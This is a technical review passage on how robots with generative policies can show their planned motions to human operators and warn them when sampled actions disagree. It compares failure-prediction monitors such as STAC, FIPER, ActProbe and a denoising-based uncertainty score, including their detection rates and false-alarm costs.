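If nobody will choose among the candidate actions, the operator needs to see only the motion the robot is about to make. Researchers have displayed such motions in several ways, including lights on the robot, projections onto the workspace, screens, and augmented-reality headsets that draw the path in the wearer's view. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak et al., 2025) reviews these methods and proposes speech as an alternative that needs no special display.

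CoRI draws the robot's planned path on a camera image, using colour to show speed and force. It divides the path wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact begins or ends, or the robot pauses for more than two seconds. A vision-language model describes each part, and a language model condenses the descriptions into one spoken sentence per part. From the second part on, each sentence is half spoken when the movement it describes begins.

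Sixteen people tried CoRI with robots that fed them, wiped their arm with a dry cloth or simulated shaving it. In each person's 18 trials, the robot used CoRI, said nothing, or said "I'm moving towards your" followed by the nearest body part. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7, including one about whether they felt confident predicting the robot's next action. Ratings for CoRI clustered near 7 and were significantly higher than those for both alternatives (*p* < 0.01).

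Participants rated their own confidence, but nobody tested whether their predictions were right. CoRI's speech was accurate. A separate language model judged how well each sentence followed from a correct description of the motion, and CoRI averaged 0.95 out of 1 on every task, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 for the fixed phrase.

The robots in this study followed preplanned paths. Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues say that CoRI does not yet support learned policies that generate short-horizon actions, partly because the language models are too slow. A four-second sentence would span five 0.8-second action chunks, and a generative policy would not yet have computed the last chunk when the sentence began.

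*Action-Sketcher* (2026) works more slowly, which suits a display better. The robot draws its intended action on the camera image with points and arrows, and a person can correct the drawing before the robot moves. In one example, the robot's plan was valid, but the person redrew it only because they preferred another strategy.

### Showing behaviour before deployment

An operator can also learn in advance what a robot tends to do, which takes no attention during the work itself. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a policy acts in its *critical states*, the situations in which the choice of action matters most. They define these states in two ways. A state is critical if the policy's action distribution has low entropy, meaning that the policy strongly prefers a few actions. Alternatively, it is critical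 if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − mean *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*,

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward after action *a* in state *s*, *t* is a threshold, and the maximum and mean run over all actions. A large gap means that acting at random would turn out much worse than acting well.

They tested the idea with 60 people and two policies for driving a simulated car on a motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, but one had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. People saw either ten critical states of each policy, ten random states or a one-minute drive, then said in which situations they would take control. Only those who saw the critical states said they would take over significantly more often from the worse policy (*p* = 0.001).

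In an earlier study of 72 people using the video game Pong, almost half of the participants who had seen a policy act correctly in a critical state still chose to take over in a similar one.

The selection works less well for a robot with several strategies. Suppose the hand is close to the bottle, and of 200 possible directions, 20 pass it safely on the left, 20 pass it safely on the right, and 160 hit it. If a safe pass is worth 1 and a collision 0, the best action is worth 1 and the average action 0.2. The gap of 0.8 makes the state critical, even though two strategies are equally good there. The entropy definition could also select this state, because a policy split evenly between two precise directions has an entropy of only 1 bit, compared with 7.6 bits for a uniform choice among all 200.

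Further back, the robot can move in almost any direction and still have time to pass the bottle on either side, so the gap is close to zero and the value-based definition excludes the state. But the policy may choose a side there. If so, the operator would see how the robot avoids the bottle but not the moment it chooses a route.

An operator who is shown only one action from a selected state learns little about how the robot's actions vary there. A person who watches the hand pass on the left once may conclude that it always does. Designers could look for states where the policy's sampled actions form well-separated groups, then show one run from each group along with that group's share of the samples. The operator would then see the right-hand route before the robot first takes it at work. Huang and colleagues' method also relies on training that rewards a policy for acting randomly when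 its choice makes little difference. A policy trained to imitate people gets no such reward, and it may strongly prefer one action only because every demonstrator had the same habit.

### How long a preview stays true

If the robot samples a new chunk every 0.8 seconds while it works, a line showing the next chunk will be out of date before most people have studied it. A single chunk also may not reveal the route. In the earlier example, the hand was only 2 centimetres to one side after the first of four chunks, so the line on the screen would run almost straight towards the bottle. *REALM* looks several steps ahead because two routes can separate slowly.

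A longer preview has to include chunks that the policy has not yet sampled. The software can simulate them with a world model, but when the robot reaches that point, the policy will sample again using a real image, and the route may differ. A display could, for example, show the motion that the robot will certainly make as a solid line and the forecast as a faint one.

A preview is most dangerous when it looks certain but the robot can still act differently. Suppose the screen shows a sampled pass on the left, but the robot draws a new sample before it moves. If the policy chooses left 90% of the time and right 10%, the robot would go right after one in ten left-hand previews. The operator would then be more surprised than without the screen, because the preview had given them a strong reason to expect a pass on the left. A colleague who had seen the screen might also be leaning in on the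 right, expecting that side to stay clear.

To make a preview binding, the software has to save the chosen chunk and execute it. If it saves only the initial noise, a new image can lead the same noise to a different route. When the chunk ends, the robot also needs one of the methods described earlier for continuing a plan, or its next draw may reverse the operator's choice.

The scene may also change while the operator is deciding. Before executing the chosen chunk, the software should compare the current image with the one it used to compute the plan. If they differ too much, the robot can stay still and display new candidates. Replacing the plan without telling the operator would cause the kind of surprise the display was meant to prevent.

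Showing candidate actions works for a robot that can pause, such as an arm about to reach across an empty table. It works much less well for a robot catching a moving object, because any plan would be out of date by the time a person approved it. Even with the arm, an operator who took five seconds to choose each of 200 reaches a day would spend about 17 minutes per robot and have their other work interrupted 200 times. A practical system would ask only when the strategies differ in a way that matters to the people nearby, and otherwise show the motion it is about to make.

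## Warning the operator when samples disagree

Asking the operator about every reach would take too much of their time, so the software needs to detect when the robot's next move is uncertain. It can do this by sampling the policy repeatedly. If it draws 100 chunks for the current image and all of them pass the bottle on the left, the next chunk will almost certainly go left too. If 60 go left and 40 go right, the software can warn the operator that the arm could take either route before it moves.

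Researchers have built such signals mainly to detect failures rather than surprises. In their tests, a warning counts as a false alarm if the run succeeds, even by an unexpected route.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the samples, but it can rank scenes in the wrong order. Suppose the samples for the hand's sideways position form two tight groups at −10 and +10 centimetres, both of which clear the bottle. Their variance is 100 square centimetres. In an unfamiliar scene, the samples might spread evenly from −8 to +8 centimetres, where the hand would hit the bottle, and their variance would be only about 21 square centimetres.

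In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) instead use entropy, which is the average surprise in bits. If the software sorts the positions into bins 2 centimetres wide, the two tight groups fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the even spread fills eight bins and has an entropy of 3 bits. Their score adds up these entropies over all the future actions in a batch of sampled chunks. It still can't distinguish an even spread over eight bins from eight equally common good strategies, but few tasks offer that many.

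Variance can also be low when the robot is in trouble. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) tested variance on a simulated robot that had to put one cup inside another. Variance was highest as the arm approached the first cup, which it grasped every time, and low as it failed to insert that cup into the second. During insertion, the outputs fell into two separate groups. A difference of 1 centimetre can decide whether the cup goes in, but two tight groups that far apart have a variance of only 0.25 cm², while harmless variation in open space with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres has a variance of 4 cm².

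### A score from the denoising process

He and colleagues wanted a diffusion policy to request help only when it needed it, so that nobody would have to watch the robot constantly. Their software picks many positions close to the robot's hand and feeds each one to the policy's network as if it were an almost finished action, rather than generating complete samples. For each position, the network returns a correction that points towards where the policy would send the hand. This takes one network evaluation per position and no extra training, but it requires a policy that outputs target positions for the hand.

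The software then fits the arrows with several *Gaussian mixtures*, each of which describes them as a different number of bell-shaped groups, and keeps the mixture that fits best. If it has *n* groups, their divergence is

*D* = (1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σ_{*i*≠*j*} (1 − cos *θ*ᵢⱼ),

where *θ*ᵢⱼ is the angle between the average arrows of groups *i* and *j*. The uncertainty score is

*U* = *D* + *αV*,

where *V* is the average variance inside the groups and *α* is a small constant. The first term measures how far the strategies point apart, and the second measures the spread within each strategy.

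If one group points 45 degrees to the left of the bottle and the other 45 degrees to the right, *D* is 1. When the hand is 60 centimetres away, straight lines to the two passing points are only about 19 degrees apart, and *D* is about 0.05. The score may stay low until the hand is close to the bottle, which leaves the operator little time. Another weakness is that *D* depends on the number of groups in the mixture. A mixture with more groups can always fit the same arrows at least as well, and the published formula has no penalty for extra groups. If the software split the left-hand group in two, *D* would fall from 1 to 0.67 even though the routes were the same.

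The robot requests help when the score exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of scores on held-out validation data. The operator then controls the robot for four steps at a time until the score falls below the threshold.

He and colleagues tested three situations in simulation. In the lifting task, the policy was trained to lift a red cube but tested on nuts, hammers and hooks. In the cup task, the cameras could not show clearly whether the cups were aligned. In the drawer task, the demonstrations showed each of three drawers being opened equally often, but the policy received no instruction about which one to open. Without help, the policy never succeeded in the first two tasks. In the third, it always opened a drawer: the bottom one in 85 of 100 runs, the middle one in 15 and the top one in none.

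They compared their score with three earlier methods. Diff-DAgger uses the diffusion policy's training loss on its own predicted actions. ThriftyDAgger combines disagreement among several networks with a learned estimate of risk, and HULA-offline estimates the variance of future reward. The table gives the average number of human-controlled steps each method needed to reach 100 per cent success.

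| Method | Lifting | Cup stacking | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULA-offline | 55.7 | 54.0 | 21.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Denoising score | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Length of a full run | 76.6 | 147.8 | 114.8 |

In a workshop version of the paper, He and colleagues say they used at least 20 rollouts per task. Each request gave the person four steps of control, which works out to about two requests per run in the drawer task. The requests came when the robot had to choose a drawer, and once the person had steered it towards the right one, the robot finished the task alone.

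On a real arm, the robot completed four tasks every time with a human controlling it for about 8.3 per cent of the steps, though the researchers did not test the competing methods there. Training on 80 steps of the operator's corrections raised the robot's success at lifting unfamiliar objects without help from 16 to 63 per cent. Training on full demonstrations totalling 132 steps raised it only to 31 per cent.

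### Comparing one chunk with the next

A second kind of signal is based on changes of plan over time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor called Sentinel. One part of it, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), uses the overlap between successive chunks of actions. In the paper's Push-T test, the last eight actions of each 16-action chunk covered the same moments as the first eight of the next.

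Two single chunks may differ just because the policy sampled them at random. STAC therefore draws a whole batch at each decision and compares the two distributions. One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is the *maximum mean discrepancy*,

*D* = mean *k*(*a*, *a*′) + mean *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 mean *k*(*a*, *b*), with *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/*β*).

Here *a* and *a*′ come from the old batch, and *b* and *b*′ from the new one. The function *k* is 1 for identical chunks and close to 0 for very different ones, and *β* sets how quickly *k* falls as the chunks become more different.

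For two tight, well-separated routes, the distance simplifies to 2(*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are the shares of left-hand samples in the old and new batches. If the samples go from evenly split to all left, because the hand has started to pass on the left, the distance is 0.5. If they go from all left to all right, it is 2. Römer and colleagues object that STAC typically gives a high score when a policy is merely settling on a strategy, as in the first of these cases. The distance can also be too low. If both batches are evenly split, it is 0, even though two successive draws will take opposite sides half the time.

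STAC adds up the distances during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from recorded successful runs. The policy also settles on a route during successful runs, so the threshold allows for a normal amount of this. They prove that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most 5 per cent, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones and there are enough recordings. They had only ten for their real robot. With that number, even a threshold at the highest recorded total can only guarantee that the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

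The table shows how often the detectors caught failed runs and how often they raised an alarm during successful ones. In the simulated task, two arms closed a box with three lids, and some of the boxes had unfamiliar sizes. In the real task, a robot pushed a chair under a table.

| Task and detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Box, output variance | 26% | 4% |
| Box, STAC | 99% | 6% |
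| Chair, output variance | 60% | 10% |
| Chair, STAC | 80% | 10% |
| Chair, STAC and video model | 100% | 10% |

The chair results come from only ten failed and ten successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, STAC took an average of 14.7 seconds to raise the alarm in a task with a 24-second limit, so an operator would often have learned of the failure late.

The video model in the last row, Sentinel's other part, is a vision-language model that uses video of the run to assess whether the robot is making progress. It took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is acceptable when the robot is steadily doing the wrong thing but too slow when it is about to knock something over.

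Christopher Agia's 2026 thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents Sentinel with the same results. The thesis still lists a limitation, which is that the monitor detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. For future systems, it suggests running a computationally intensive look-ahead with a world model only when the policy's uncertainty is high.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer detector that tries to give earlier warning without extra samples, using only the chunks the policy already produces. It calculates the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of two successive chunks. It also calculates the overall size of the current chunk, since oversized corrections often precede a failure. A small network estimates the probability of failure from these two numbers, the elapsed time and a description of the task,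 and this adds about 3 milliseconds per decision. Unlike STAC, ActProbe needs failed runs as well as successful ones for training.

Huang, Li and colleagues measured how well the score after the first quarter of a run separated failures from successes. Their measure amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, and guessing would give 50 per cent. On tasks absent from its training, ActProbe reached 71 to 76 per cent, and a single-chunk version of STAC reached 65 to 74. Both scores help predict the outcome, but even ActProbe would rank about one pair in four in the wrong order.

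### Three causes of disagreement

An alarm is more useful if the operator knows why the samples disagree. The robot may have several good strategies, the scene may be unfamiliar, or the policy may keep changing its plan. Each cause produces different signs and needs a different response from the operator.

| Cause | Samples for one image | Successive chunks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several good strategies | Separate, tight groups | Settle on one group | Notice |
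| Unfamiliar scene | Often widely spread | May or may not settle | Pause and question |
| Erratic switching | May be spread or tight | Keep changing | Stop and takeover |

If both routes past the bottle are safe, a *notice* is enough. The robot could display a line on the screen saying that its hand may go either way, and carry on. In the drawer task, the robot needs to ask a question even though the policy can open a drawer well, because only the person knows which drawer they want. The robot would also need to ask if a colleague were standing to the right of the bottle.

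A policy may still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. The box-closing policy succeeded in 41 per cent of runs with boxes of unfamiliar size, but detectors that checked only for unfamiliar images raised a false alarm in all of those successful runs. An automatic takeover would have wasted the operator's time in each one. The robot should instead pause and ask the operator to look. The operator can then let it continue, steer it or take control.

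When the policy keeps switching, asking the operator about the route helps little, because the next chunk of actions may not follow the answer. The software should stop the arm before offering the operator control, because correcting a moving hand can cause a collision, as in the earlier takeover example. These three responses are proposals that none of the studies tested on people.

Software needs more than one signal to tell why samples disagree. FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, checks for both high entropy and unfamiliar observations. To detect unfamiliar observations, it uses a network trained on successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights. The copy is less accurate when an observation is unfamiliar. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period, so it raises none when the policy acts consistently in a new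 scene or has several options in a familiar one. Römer and colleagues report that, across five environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the other methods they tested.

This is sensible for detecting failures, but it suppresses the warning when an operator may expect the robot to choose the left option and see it choose the right. A robot would need a separate notice for familiar choices.

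The score of He and colleagues has the opposite limitation. It indicates that help may be useful but not what kind, since it rose for the choice of drawer, for unfamiliar objects and for cups whose alignment the cameras could not show. Looking at its two terms separately would not fully solve this, because distinct groups of outputs are not necessarily good strategies. The policy's outputs formed two distinct groups during the failed cup insertions.

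### When the samples agree on a mistake

All of these signals depend on disagreement, so they can miss a policy that is consistently wrong. In tests where the robot mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC detected only 44 per cent of failures. Adding the video model raised this to 93 per cent, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. An operator therefore can't assume that the robot is right just because no warning appears.

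A policy that has collapsed onto one strategy creates a related problem. If 97.6 per cent of its samples go left, their entropy is only 0.16 bits, so the alarm will not sound even on the rare run when the robot goes right. A threshold low enough to catch those runs would trigger the alarm on nearly every run.

Software could avoid this by checking the chunk that the robot is about to execute. Suppose two of 100 samples go right, and so does the chosen chunk. The software could announce an unusual route just before the arm moves, and give no notice when the chosen chunk goes left. A robot that goes right in 2.4 per cent of 200 daily reaches would give about five notices a day. As with any preview, the robot would have to execute the chunk that the software checked.

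### The cost of samples and alarms

Agia and colleagues drew 256 chunks per decision for Push-T and the chair task, where they expected several strategies, and 32 for tasks with less variety. They describe the added computation as negligible because a GPU can process a batch in parallel. That may not hold for a large vision-language-action model, which already needs most of the available time to compute one chunk. More samples also may not help. Huang, Li and colleagues report that an earlier reproduction of STAC worked better with the policy's single chunks than with repeated sampling.

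Demands on the operator's attention are harder to reduce than computing time. Suppose a robot makes 200 runs a day and fails in ten. At STAC's detection and false-alarm rates on the chair task, the operator would receive eight correct alarms and 19 false ones. With about seven in ten alarms false, the operator would probably start to ignore them. Raising the alarm threshold would interrupt the operator less often but miss more failures.

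The number of alarms also depends on whether the threshold applies to a run or to a single decision. STAC's limit of 5 per cent covers a whole successful run. The threshold of He and colleagues applies to each decision. If 5 per cent of decisions exceeded it independently, a reach with five decisions would trigger at least one request 23 per cent of the time, or on about 45 of 200 reaches a day. High scores tend to occur together at difficult moments, so the real number would probably be lower.

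In He and colleagues' experiments, a person helped the robot using a keyboard. They counted the steps of help but did not measure how much work the requests caused or whether the person could predict the robot's next move. Four steps of help count the same whether the operator was already watching or had to turn away from another robot and work out what was happening. They leave to future work how a robot should convey its uncertainty and intentions to people. Agia and colleagues evaluated their alarms against the outcomes of runs, which shows how well an alarm predicts failure but not whether an operator would notice it, understand it or respond in time.
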